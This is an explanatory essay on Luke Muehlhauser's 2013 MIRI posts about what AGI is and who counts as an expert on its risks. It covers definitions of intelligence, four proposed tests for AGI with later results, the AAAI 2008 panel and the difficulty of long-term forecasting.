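# Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 posts on what AGI is and who is an expert on its risks

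## The two posts and the idea of general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can solve a wide range of problems in a wide range of settings. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote two blog posts on what AGI is and who is an expert on its risks.

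The first post, MIRI's *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts*, published in the spring, describes two kinds of specialist whom MIRI hoped to find and train, one in forecasting AGI and its effects, the other in the mathematics of trustworthy designs. Muehlhauser adds that AI researchers tend not to know the debate about AGI's effects, since studying those effects is not their job. The second, MIRI's *What is AGI?*, of 11 August, responds to a complaint he often heard, that nobody can say much about AGI because the term has no proper definition. He sketches the idea and lists four possible tests for it, from a conversation test to the automation of jobs. An earlier post, MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), of 19 June, lays much of the groundwork.

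MIRI is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000 on the premise that creating "Friendly AI", meaning AI that people can trust, might be an unusually efficient way of doing good, as Muehlhauser explained in *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013), a newsletter to supporters. Until early 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute and put much of its effort into building a movement. It then relaunched as an organization for mathematical research, which Muehlhauser said in the April issue of *Greetings from The Executive Director* had been its goal for roughly a decade. The experts post was part of that relaunch. MIRI depended on private donations and was short of both people and money, and Muehlhauser ends the post by saying he hopes to guide people who might want to contribute. It helps to know that he was recruiting, though none of this counts against his arguments.

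Muehlhauser moved in 2015 to the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its staff page, *Luke Muehlhauser*, lists him as managing director for AI governance and international policy. He also ran its work on US AI policy until 2026, when he began handing it to a new colleague, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026).

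### The complaint that AGI is ill-defined

Muehlhauser was responding to real critics, and he quotes three of them in MIRI's June post. Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American association for AI research, refused to say when human-level AI would arrive because he did not accept that the notion was meaningful. William Uther, another AI scientist, thought the term was not well defined, and Alan Bundy thought the concept was not "well formed". Hayes was answering Alexander Kruel, who put a set of questions about AI risk to many people between 2011 and 2013. Gyrodiot (2020) collected the interviews in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*.

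In his full answer to Kruel, Hayes did more than ask for a definition. He argued that machines already beat people in some respects and fall short in others, and that intelligence has too many facets to be measured on a single scale, as sea level is. If that is right, a better definition will not help, because there are no "levels" for it to describe.

The June post answers the milder complaint, that the definition is missing. Muehlhauser says that useful work often comes before exact definition, and he borrows from Bertrand Russell the idea that people become more precise as they go along. The physicist Milan Ćirković supplied him with the example of number, which people used in calculations for millennia before axiomatic set theory gave mathematicians a proper modern definition of it in the twentieth century.

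His other example is the self-driving car, which engineers improved for decades without settling what counts as "self-driving". The phrase has had vague meanings since the 1930s, and it was unclear whether a car that followed a buried cable qualified. A modified Studebaker in the 1950s detected obstacles with sound waves and braked for them, but someone had to program every turn in advance. The VaMoRs vehicles of the 1980s steered by computer vision but were not fit for public roads. In 1995 a car from the Navlab project crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2% of the trip. By 2013 Google's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles without an accident under computer control, though they still had trouble with snow and difficult merges.

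This holds up well as a defense of research, but a footnote to the post shows why it worked for cars. The engineers could do without a precise definition of the goal because they had exact measures of progress all along (accident rates, speed, how often the car got stuck, and what share of a trip it drove unaided). Muehlhauser says AI researchers have exact measures too, but nobody knows how much each measured step contributes to AGI. This is a large difference, because a car that drives farther unaided is plainly closer to being a self-driving car, whereas a better chess program may or may not be closer to AGI.

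The defense fails for forecasting. Suppose that in 1985 someone gave a 90% chance to self-driving cars by 2000. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The forecaster scores an excellent 0.01 if the Navlab car counts as self-driving, but 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1, if it does not. The difference comes entirely from the definition, since everyone agrees on what the car did.

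Muehlhauser had reason to care about this, because his experts post recommends, following the forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, that people make numerical estimates which others can score. He had also published a forecast of his own in May 2013. *MIRI May Newsletter* repeats his view that nobody should be 70% confident that AI is less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it is more than 100 years away. He didn't offer a test for deciding when "AI" in this sense had arrived until three months later. But in June he had already granted that a term which carries no information is useless, and said he was working towards a definition that is "stipulative" (the author chooses it) and "operational" (it names a test or measurement that decides the matter).

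People who run surveys have solved the problem by defining their terms in the question. Kruel switched to asking about AI roughly as good as humans, perhaps unevenly, at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Of his 37 interviewees, 20 gave full numerical answers, with median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%, according to *Kruel AI Interviews*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on AI timelines. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts about a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The combined medians for the same probabilities were 2022, 2040 and 2075, according to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*.

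Later surveys changed the definition again. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* required unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet Field's definition but fail the 2016 one because it couldn't plumb a bathroom. Forecasts based on either definition are easier to score than forecasts about "human-level AI", as Muehlhauser would want. But a reader who compares dates from different surveys may be comparing different respondents' opinions about different events.

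The AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury has since made the same complaint. On the radio program Science Friday, she said that "AGI" is deliberately vague, so that listeners fill in the story and frighten themselves. She also objected to OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable tasks, because it lets corporations decide what intelligence means. A more precise definition would not answer this second objection, since an exact test can still measure the wrong thing. Muehlhauser's examples of number and the car are not relevant to that problem.

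### Intelligence as results divided by resources

Muehlhauser builds his definition of intelligence in two steps, starting from the work of the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their 2007 paper, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, lists some 70 definitions, and in related work they summarized what the definitions had in common in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, whether animal, person or program. Muehlhauser calls this ability optimization power, the power to shape the world to fit one's preferences.

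Muehlhauser likes this definition because an observer can measure performance from outside, without first settling whether the agent is conscious or how it reaches its results. People also care mostly about performance in AI, such as whether a system could replace workers or improve itself without help. The definition also allows very different agents to be judged by the same measure. He cites the engineer James Albus, who wanted a definition that covered an insect and an Einstein, a thermostat and the most sophisticated computer anyone could build.

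The second step is to account for resources. If two agents achieve the same things but one uses far fewer resources, that one seems to be acting more intelligently. Muehlhauser therefore divides optimization power by resources used. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI research fellow, called the result "efficient cross-domain optimization", and MIRI adopted it as its working definition of intelligence. The idea of counting resources was already in Legg's catalogue. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes a definition from the catalogue by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

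To see what the division does, we could give three hypothetical agents the same ten goals, spread over ten different environments, and record what each agent achieves and what resources it uses.

| Agent | Goals met | Electricity | Time | Goals per kilowatt-hour | Goals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 kWh | 20 hours | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 8 | 40 kWh | 2 hours | 0.2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 kWh | 1 hour | 10 | 1 |

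A and B have equal optimization power. A is ten times as intelligent as B if resources are measured in electricity, which matches the intuition behind the definition, but only a tenth as intelligent if they are measured in time. Muehlhauser gives no unit for resources or optimization power, so the definition doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

Agent C raises a different problem. It does almost nothing, but it uses so little electricity that it ranks as the most intelligent of the three when electricity is the resource counted. Albus's thermostat might also score very well on this measure. Requiring success across many domains helps, but an agent can still score well on a plain ratio by attempting little.

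Muehlhauser concedes in a footnote that the definition is "still pretty vague". He suggests there that it could be tightened by averaging an agent's success over a standard range of goals and a standard range of environments, with a penalty for resource use. This would also deal with agent C. If the penalty is, for example, a tenth of a point per kilowatt-hour, subtracted from the average, A scores 7.6, B scores 4 and C scores 0.99, which is a sensible order. If the penalty is a tenth of a point per hour instead, B overtakes A again, with 7.8 against 6. Somebody still has to choose which resource use to penalize, and that choice can change the ranking.

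Somebody also has to choose the goals and environments. Muehlhauser would weight them towards human concerns, with science ahead of abstract art and the solar system ahead of the inside of a black hole. Hayes's objection applies again here. Once the weights are set, intelligence can be given a single number, but other weights would rank the same machines differently, and no fact about the machines determines which weights are correct. This isn't a problem for Muehlhauser, since he offers the definition as a stipulation. But a claim such as "this system is more intelligent than a human" always depends on a choice of tasks, which a careful speaker would state.

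Muehlhauser defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" in June, but in August *What is AGI?* used the same phrase to define *general* intelligence. The shift does little harm, because the June definition already included breadth. His habit of using "AGI" and "human-level AI" interchangeably is more awkward. He had come to prefer "AGI" because many AI researchers disliked the term "human-level" but did not mind a contrast between narrow and general. But breadth and level are separate matters, since a machine could in principle handle every sort of problem only as well as a slow ten-year-old.

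### The Kludge AI

In MIRI's August post, Muehlhauser explains general intelligence by describing a system that lacks it. Computers in 2013 were far better than people at some tasks, about equal at others and worse at the rest. He imagines a team joining the best narrow programs into one system, which he calls a "Kludge AI", a kludge being a clumsy assembly of ill-matched parts. It would be superhuman at a few things, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Muehlhauser thought Google might be attempting something similar. Its head of research, Alfred Spector, had proposed what he called the combination hypothesis, that a system combining a store of facts, language processing and neural networks, with humans in the loop to give feedback, would become intelligent.

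The Kludge AI resembles a person in two ways. Both are poor or middling at most tasks and excel at a few, and the Kludge AI's abilities would probably correlate, as people's do. Psychologists find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they explain this with a general factor, *g*. If several copies of the Kludge AI ran on different amounts of hardware, the copies with more would do better at many tasks, so a statistician would find a general factor there too. Muehlhauser warns against leaning on the analogy, since people with higher IQs do not have much larger brains. Still, scores that rise together across many tests do not establish that a system is general, because they can come from a shared supply of computing power.

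He says the Kludge AI "wouldn't necessarily" be able to solve "somewhat-arbitrary problems in somewhat-arbitrary environments" or transfer what it learns in one domain to another. This wording leaves open the possibility that a large enough kludge might acquire these abilities.

The best argument that today's general-purpose models are not kludges begins with how developers make them. Instead of joining a translation program to a coding program, developers train one network on an enormous mixture of material, and that same network translates, writes software, interprets photographs and works on mathematics. Given a few sentences of description or a handful of examples, it will also attempt tasks its developers never planned for. Such a model routinely transfers what it learns from one setting to another. For example, it can learn a fact from English text and use it to answer a question in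 Portuguese.

The case for yes starts from the same training. If the material covers nearly everything people write about, and developers add practice on whole families of tasks, then a model's breadth may be thousands of narrow skills inside one set of numbers. Many products also attach search engines and other separate tools to the model, and developers train models on human feedback, which is close to Spector's recipe. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation with Arvind Narayanan for CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that current systems lack awareness of their own knowledge and a memory of their own experiences. Each conversation starts fresh unless the system can reach a lasting record, whereas a person remembers what they learned at work the day before.

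Mitchell's point about memory is somewhat weaker now, because many assistants and software agents keep such records. Usually, though, they store notes and leave the network unchanged, so the model looks up its past experience more than it learns from it. The argument about what the training material covers is harder to answer, but the leading models now prove mathematical results that no one had proved before, and their training material cannot have contained those proofs. The models' uneven abilities don't settle the question either way, since the humans Muehlhauser describes are uneven too.

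By Muehlhauser's two criteria, the leading models look general for problems that someone can pose on a computer. The claim is much weaker for physical settings such as a stranger's kitchen or a building site. Whether that disqualifies the models depends on how broadly one reads "somewhat-arbitrary", for which Muehlhauser set no threshold. He admitted that the idea is "difficult to operationalize", but offered four tests as an attempt to do so.

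## Four tests for AGI and how they have fared

MIRI's August post lists four tests for AGI in what Muehlhauser calls "(apparent) increasing order of difficulty": holding a conversation, making a pot of coffee, earning a university degree and doing a list of jobs. He took all four from other people, and leans towards the last.

### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange written messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. People have interpreted the proposal in many ways, so Muehlhauser uses the version from Hugh Loebner's annual competition, which from 1990 offered $100,000 to the first program to pass. The exact conditions for that prize were to be settled only after a program had won a smaller prize of $25,000, which none had done by 2013. Muehlhauser expected that a program would have to fool half the judges in a 30-minute freeform conversation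 while also interpreting sound and pictures.

The competition has since ended, but researchers have run similar tests. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. Across 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. In a second experiment with 15-minute conversations, they picked the newer GPT-5 59% of the time. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time in the short games and 17% in the long ones, which shows they weren't just guessing.

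The models owed much of this to instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5's figure fell to 36% when it had only some background and an instruction to convince the judge that it was human. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a developer could train the same behavior into a model. That seems fair, but a person still had to work out what a convincing human sounds like.

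A Finnish experiment came closer to Loebner's 30 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, which has less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and spoken forms. They had the model write its own instructions. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but each participant was also answering someone else's questions, and the median judge asked only five questions. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial Finnish as a sign that they were talking to a human were wrong more often than right.

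Segersven and Henttonen counted this as a pass because accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, but that standard is easy to meet with only 36 judges. Their accuracy score runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (chance) to 1 (always right), and the result was 0.03. The spread they report implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. A score of 0.36 would mean that about two thirds of verdicts were right, if nobody was undecided. The larger American experiments are better evidence that people cannot tell the difference.

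Machines do much worse once judges can hear them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played listeners recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds and asked whether one of the speakers was a machine. Listeners judged the nine voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. The systems were coherent and remembered what the other speaker had told them, but their rhythm, emphasis and emotion revealed that they were machines. These judgments date from 2025, and voice systems have improved since.

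The nearest result to Loebner's audio-visual condition is from October 2026, when the video company Tavus announced that 48% of people who had a one-minute video call with its Griffin model believed they had been talking to a real person. That was 26 of 54 people, according to 张 (2026) in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*. The company's previous system had fooled 2.4%. But the calls were much shorter than thirty minutes, and the callers had no real person to compare Griffin with, which Jones and Bergen think makes a judge's task harder.

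A longer call would also give an avatar more chances to misread the person it is talking to. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *UUBench*, showed nine avatar systems 216 clips of people speaking and used software to score the replies. All nine got positive marks for overall quality, and all nine got negative marks for responding to what people conveyed with their faces, gaze, head movements and gestures. In one clip a man who has quit his job says "I'm dead", and a Tavus avatar dwells on whether he is joking and misses his distress. (This was probably not Griffin, which Tavus has opened only to a few trusted testers.)

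Models have fooled half the judges in written conversations, but nobody has yet reported a system doing so for 30 minutes on video. I expect one will before long, given how much Tavus improved between two systems, but that would not tell us much about AGI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. Judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of their games, and not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs of a human, so a very capable machine would have to hide what it knows to pass.

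### The coffee test and the robot student

Ben Goertzel and colleagues proposed the coffee test in 2012. A robot must go into an average American house and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine, understanding its buttons and locating the coffee in a cabinet. They were responding to Steve Wozniak, Apple's co-founder, who predicted in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could do this in an unfamiliar house. Muehlhauser says such a robot should "perhaps" count as generally intelligent.

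The test covers many skills that the Turing test doesn't, such as searching a room, handling objects and guessing where strangers keep things, but it omits almost everything people do with language or abstract thought. It also sets no time limit or number of houses to try, so judges could disagree about whether a robot that succeeds in one of twenty kitchens has passed.

The test is hard because the house is unfamiliar. A robot that presses the button on a machine it has practiced with hundreds of times shows little more than good control of its arm. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, which is much closer to what Goertzel had in mind. To make coffee, a robot would also have to deal with closed cabinets and a machine whose controls it may never have seen. A convincing demonstration would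 use a house chosen by someone outside the company.

Goertzel's other test, also from 2012, is the robot college student. He would say that AGI exists once a robot can enroll in a human university, take classes in the same way as humans and get its degree. Leading models can write essays, solve problem sets and answer exam questions in many subjects, and a model that proves new theorems can handle undergraduate algebra. But taking classes "in the same way as humans" also means attending seminars, working in a laboratory, joining group projects and remembering in the third year what one learned in the first.

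How much physical skill the robot needs depends on which degree it pursues. Someone can earn a mathematics degree online with hardly any physical work, while a nursing student has to learn to handle patients. Goertzel does not specify a subject. In a sensible version of the test, the subject would be chosen at random, or at least after the developers have finished building the robot.

A robot could also fail the test despite being able to do everything a degree requires, because no university would admit it. Nilsson fixed a similar problem in his own test.

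### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, first proposed that AI programs must be able to perform the jobs people ordinarily perform. Later in the same discussion, he required only that a program have the potential to completely automate economically important jobs, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did. The change also means that a machine does not fail the test because a union, a regulator or a cautious employer keeps people in the job.

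The drawback is that employment figures can't show whether machines have passed, so their potential has to be tested directly. Muehlhauser suggests drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each and giving the exams to machines. His example is the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's license.

He admits this is a bit "unfair", since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. He answers that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI should be able to train itself much faster. Being able to learn a job when asked is closer to general intelligence than already being able to do it. The exams would detect this ability to learn only if the machine had not prepared for them beforehand.

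The proposal still leaves a lot open. Suppose the list has ten jobs and a machine passes eight exams, for bookkeeper, translator, programmer, paralegal, travel agent, copy editor, market analyst and customer service agent. It fails the exams for truck driver and nurse. Suppose also that the eight desk jobs employ 4 million people at an average of $90,000 a year, and the other two employ 6 million at $50,000. (All these figures are invented.)

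| How the jobs count | Share passed | Passes at 50%? | Passes at 75%? | Passes at 100%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each job equally | 80% | Yes | Yes | No |
| By number of workers | 40% | No | No | No |
| By total wages | 55% | Yes | No | No |

Muehlhauser does not specify the jobs, their weights or the pass mark, so we cannot tell from his definition whether this machine is an AGI. The choice of jobs matters as much as the weights and pass mark. If an electrician, a cook and a hairdresser replaced the paralegal, the travel agent and the copy editor, and the machine failed those exams too, the same machine would pass only five out of ten. A pass mark of 100% makes the weights irrelevant, but it also lets a single awkward job decide the result.

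Vocational exams are also limited as tests for AGI because they are designed for people. A driving examiner does not check whether the candidate understands that a child may follow a ball into the road, because practically every adult does. A machine could therefore pass a good exam for humans and still lack something the examiners never thought to test.

### Two benchmarks close to Nilsson's test

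Two groups have since built something like the exams Muehlhauser had in mind. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the quality of the best models' work was approaching that of the experts, and scores had been rising roughly linearly over time.

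The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the other benchmark, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025. It tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, and the best agent completed only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard. Both results are more than a year old, and several newer generations of models have replaced the ones tested. The results are still useful for seeing how two reasonable tests of whether AI can do a job could produce such different results for the same period.

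Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the work. A GDPval task is a piece of a job that someone has already separated out and described, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they got more context. A freelance project has many parts, and one bad part can make the whole project unusable. A model that does each part acceptably 90% of the time might look nearly expert on single tasks, but it would get every part of a 20-part project right only about 12% of the time if the parts are independent.

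The two benchmark papers also differ in how much human help they consider. Patwardhan and colleagues examine whether models working under human oversight could do the tasks faster and more cheaply than experts alone. This matters a great deal to employers, but Nilsson asked for complete automation, so the Remote Labor Index is closer to his test. Neither benchmark measures much of what the truck driver or the nurse does, since both consist of work that can be delivered as a file.

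### Chess, driverless cars and the order of difficulty

Muehlhauser follows his four tests with a warning that earlier tests had looked just as convincing. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of ultra-intelligence. By 2013 machines had been beating the best human players for about 15 years, and Muehlhauser still thought AGI was probably several decades away.

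Newell and colleagues had noted that there might be a trick to chess, a method that was very effective and perhaps simple but as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg, though they did not foresee one.

Muehlhauser's other example is Google's driverless car. He thinks that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might well have considered such a car AGI, because it has to act on its own at high speed in a complicated and uncertain world. Google built the car using what he calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road and parking lot in the country in great detail beforehand.

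Like chess, the text version of the Turing test turned out to be a poor measure of general ability. Passing was weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing hoped, and the models' slang and introverted persona look like a cheat. But the first systems to pass were unusually general. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, they can also write software and summarize contracts.

Google's cheat would not work on the coffee test, because nobody can map every kitchen in advance, though a company could train robots in so many kitchens that few were still unfamiliar. No single trick would pass the employment test's exams in both nursing and bookkeeping, but ten narrow programs, each built for one exam and joined together, could pass all ten. Such a system is more or less the Kludge AI that Muehlhauser says in the same post is not generally intelligent. The employment test is his favorite,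 but as he wrote it, it measures AI's potential effect on the economy better than it measures generality. To close the loophole, the examiners would have to add jobs that the developers did not know about.

The order of difficulty hasn't held up well either, so Muehlhauser was right to put "apparent" in brackets. A model with no body cannot attempt the second test, making coffee, but it can do much of the written work for a degree and many of the desk tasks in the employment test. Models have passed written versions of the first test, but nobody has reported a pass on Loebner's audio-visual version. Muehlhauser ranked the tests as wholes, but progress has depended more on whether a task can be done through a screen. The full employment test could still be the hardest, since a complete list of jobs would include many physical ones.

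### Later definitions

Two later proposals try to measure AGI without choosing a single task. In 2023 Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that this framework separates depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can handle). It can therefore classify both a superhuman but narrow chess program and a broad but mediocre chatbot.

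*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, goes back to a fixed threshold. An AGI must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The method borrows from psychologists' tests of people, which divide intelligence into broad abilities, and scores each AI system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. A machine therefore cannot make up for a bad memory with excellent mathematics, as it could in the ten-job example with a lower pass mark.

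*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this definition with naming its comparison group precisely and drawing on a century of work on test design. When applied to GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), the definition produced a "jagged" profile, with strong results on knowledge and serious weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories. The same paper criticizes the definition because it does not specify whether a system may rely on prompting. Turing test results suggest that prompting can matter a lot, since different instructions raised GPT-4.5's result from 36% to 73%.

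Hendrycks and colleagues measure only cognitive abilities, so an AGI by their definition would not need to be able to make coffee or drive a truck. Nilsson's definition would require those abilities if the jobs on its list involved them. A machine could meet either definition and fail the other, so whether a company's claim to have built AGI is true can depend on the definition used.

Muehlhauser expected to pick a new working definition "sometime in the next 20 years", or by 2033. In his later work on AI policy, he has often written about "transformative AI" instead. Open Philanthropy, his employer, used that term for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition is based on AI's effects on the world rather than a test that a machine must pass, so people may not be able to apply it confidently until the change has begun.

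## What makes someone an expert on AGI

If people can recognize AGI with confidence only after its effects have begun, until then they will have to rely on someone's judgment about what AGI will do and how to make it safe. In MIRI's experts post, Muehlhauser describes a specialist for each question.

AGI impact experts forecast AI progress and AGI's effects on society, and work out which actions are most likely to help humanity get through AGI's arrival safely. Friendly AI experts work on the mathematics of trustworthy designs. MIRI chose the name "Friendly AI" partly to avoid sounding too knowledgeable, since a name like "Ethical AI" might make people think they could look the subject up in an encyclopedia.

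AI researchers study or build AI systems, and the job doesn't require skill at forecasting AGI's effects or making AGI safe. For example, an engineer who makes speech recognition more accurate hasn't shown any talent for predicting what AGI would do to the labor market, or for proving that a design is safe. Friendly AI experts also do technical work, so the distinction isn't simply between people who build AI and people who study its effects. One person could be an AI researcher, a forecaster of AGI's effects and a Friendly AI expert, but Muehlhauser argues that being an AI researcher does not by itself make someone either of the other two.

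### Ericsson's standard

Muehlhauser uses the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson's definition of expertise as reliably superior performance on representative tasks. This means an expert must repeatedly outperform other people on tasks that capture what the field is for.

In chess, for example, players with higher ratings from tournament games also choose better moves in the laboratory. Ericsson (2006), in *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, describes a test in which players of different strengths are asked to choose the best move in the same positions, taken from unpublished games between masters. Ratings are also related to results in faster games. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports that players' ranks in tournaments with five minutes per game accounted for between 64% and 81% of the variance in their ranks by ordinary rating.

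Stock picking fails the test because financial advisers, despite their training, experience and the respect of their colleagues, do not make reliably better forecasts than novices. Ericsson found the same pattern in other fields. Clinical psychologists with longer training and more experience do not treat patients more successfully, and wine experts who cannot see the label describe a wine only slightly better than regular drinkers do. General physicians get worse at diagnosing heart sounds and X-rays in the years after their training.

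Muehlhauser does not want to rely on recognition by peers, because a community of "AGI impact experts" could give one another titles and still predict no better than anyone else. In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, Ericsson also cites the possibility that some experts keep their clients by projecting extreme self-confidence, even after their advice has turned out badly.

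Someone who predicts the effects of AGI may wait decades for a result and will get only one, whereas a chess player learns within hours whether the game was won and plays thousands of games. Muehlhauser therefore has to break expertise into parts, some of which are easier to check.

### Scholastic expertise and the AAAI panel

Muehlhauser expects both kinds of expert to have at least scholastic expertise, which means knowing the main debates, the usual arguments and counterarguments, and who makes them. His example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who by 2013 had spent more than a decade, on and off, studying the effects of AGI.

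Muehlhauser cites the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008, as an example of AI researchers who lacked expertise on AGI. He writes that it was "hard to see much value" in the panel's projections about AGI because no member had known scholastic expertise in the subject. Only one member, Alan Mackworth, was even "barely" involved in the wider community that studied machine ethics.

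The panel's 25 members, listed on AAAI's website, included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. They talked by email and phone for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman 2009), the chairs' interim report, says that the members were skeptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control. One group proposed telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. But the members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

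So the panel was more open to research on these risks than a reader of Muehlhauser's post would guess. Its members also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, so they knew something of the debate. But his criticism is fair where the report is most confident. Horvitz and Selman recommend sharing the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort" without giving them, so a reader cannot tell whether the panel had an answer to the arguments or merely found them far-fetched.

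The panel did better on questions about the nearer future. It warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn and reason. The chairs believed nobody had done this yet, but attackers now use AI. Members who knew nothing of Bostrom's work could foresee this risk because it depended on what AI techniques can do, which was their subject.

In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the 2009 panel saw no great urgency and felt that warnings from outside the field were too alarmist. Five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Selman adds that researchers had not anticipated the success of neural networks, and that many had moved away from them. This partly supports Muehlhauser, since leading AI researchers had misjudged the pace of their own field. However,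 they changed their minds because of progress in AI, which they were well placed to notice, and Selman does not credit any new familiarity with the philosophical debate.

Muehlhauser concedes that scholastic expertise may be worth little, since people who have it may be no better than others at anything except saying which arguments are under discussion. He mentions experts in Zoroastrian theology and theoretical time travel, who know their literatures thoroughly, but that knowledge is not evidence that time travel is coming. So by Ericsson's standard, the post does not show that Bostrom was an expert on AGI's impact any more than the panel was.

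Scholastic knowledge is still modestly useful. Someone who has never encountered an argument can't have answered it, and a newcomer is likely to propose a safeguard that others have already shown to fail. This is a good reason to discount a quick dismissal by someone who hasn't read the literature, but a much weaker reason to believe someone who has.

### Weak evidence and distant dates

Muehlhauser also wants experts who respond accurately to weak evidence. Scientists in most fields can wait until the evidence is overwhelming, but nobody can run trials of AGI because it does not exist yet.

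This is hard because small errors in weighing each piece of evidence can add up to a very different conclusion. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a forecaster gives a claim a 10% chance, then sees five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Each piece doubles the odds, so they rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of 78%. A forecaster who ignores each piece as too slight to matter stays at 10%. One who judges each piece to be 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true ends up at 46%, and one who judges it to be three times as likely ends up at 96%.

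He thought people could probably learn to do this better, because hardly anyone had tried. The best musicians practice four hours a day for years, and Bobby Fischer reportedly spent 14 hours a day on chess during one period, but nobody trained their judgment that hard. This is plausible, but Ericsson's research also suggests a difficulty, since chess players and musicians improve through practice that shows them their mistakes. People can practice estimating city populations and check their answers at once, but nobody has shown that this carries over to arguments about AGI.

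The same problem is worse in forecasting. Muehlhauser admits that nobody had found a reliable method for long-term technological forecasting, and that both experts and laypeople were especially bad at predicting AI. He passes on Horowitz and Tetlock's advice that forecasters should not only give numerical estimates but also name signposts that would show which scenario is unfolding, and compare their forecasts with group averages, which usually beat most of the individuals in the group. He also takes an idea from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who suggest splitting a long forecast into parts, some of which will resolve sooner. They add that progress is moderately predictable when it comes from hard work and money, but not when it needs new ideas.

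By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 37 resolved, independent questions to tell someone who gets 70% of even-odds questions right from someone who is guessing. A person who forecasts events 20 years away cannot build up that record in time for it to be useful. Questions about the next year of AI progress resolve quickly, and forecasting tournaments have found people who are unusually good at forecasting about that far ahead, but skill over one year might not extend to 20.

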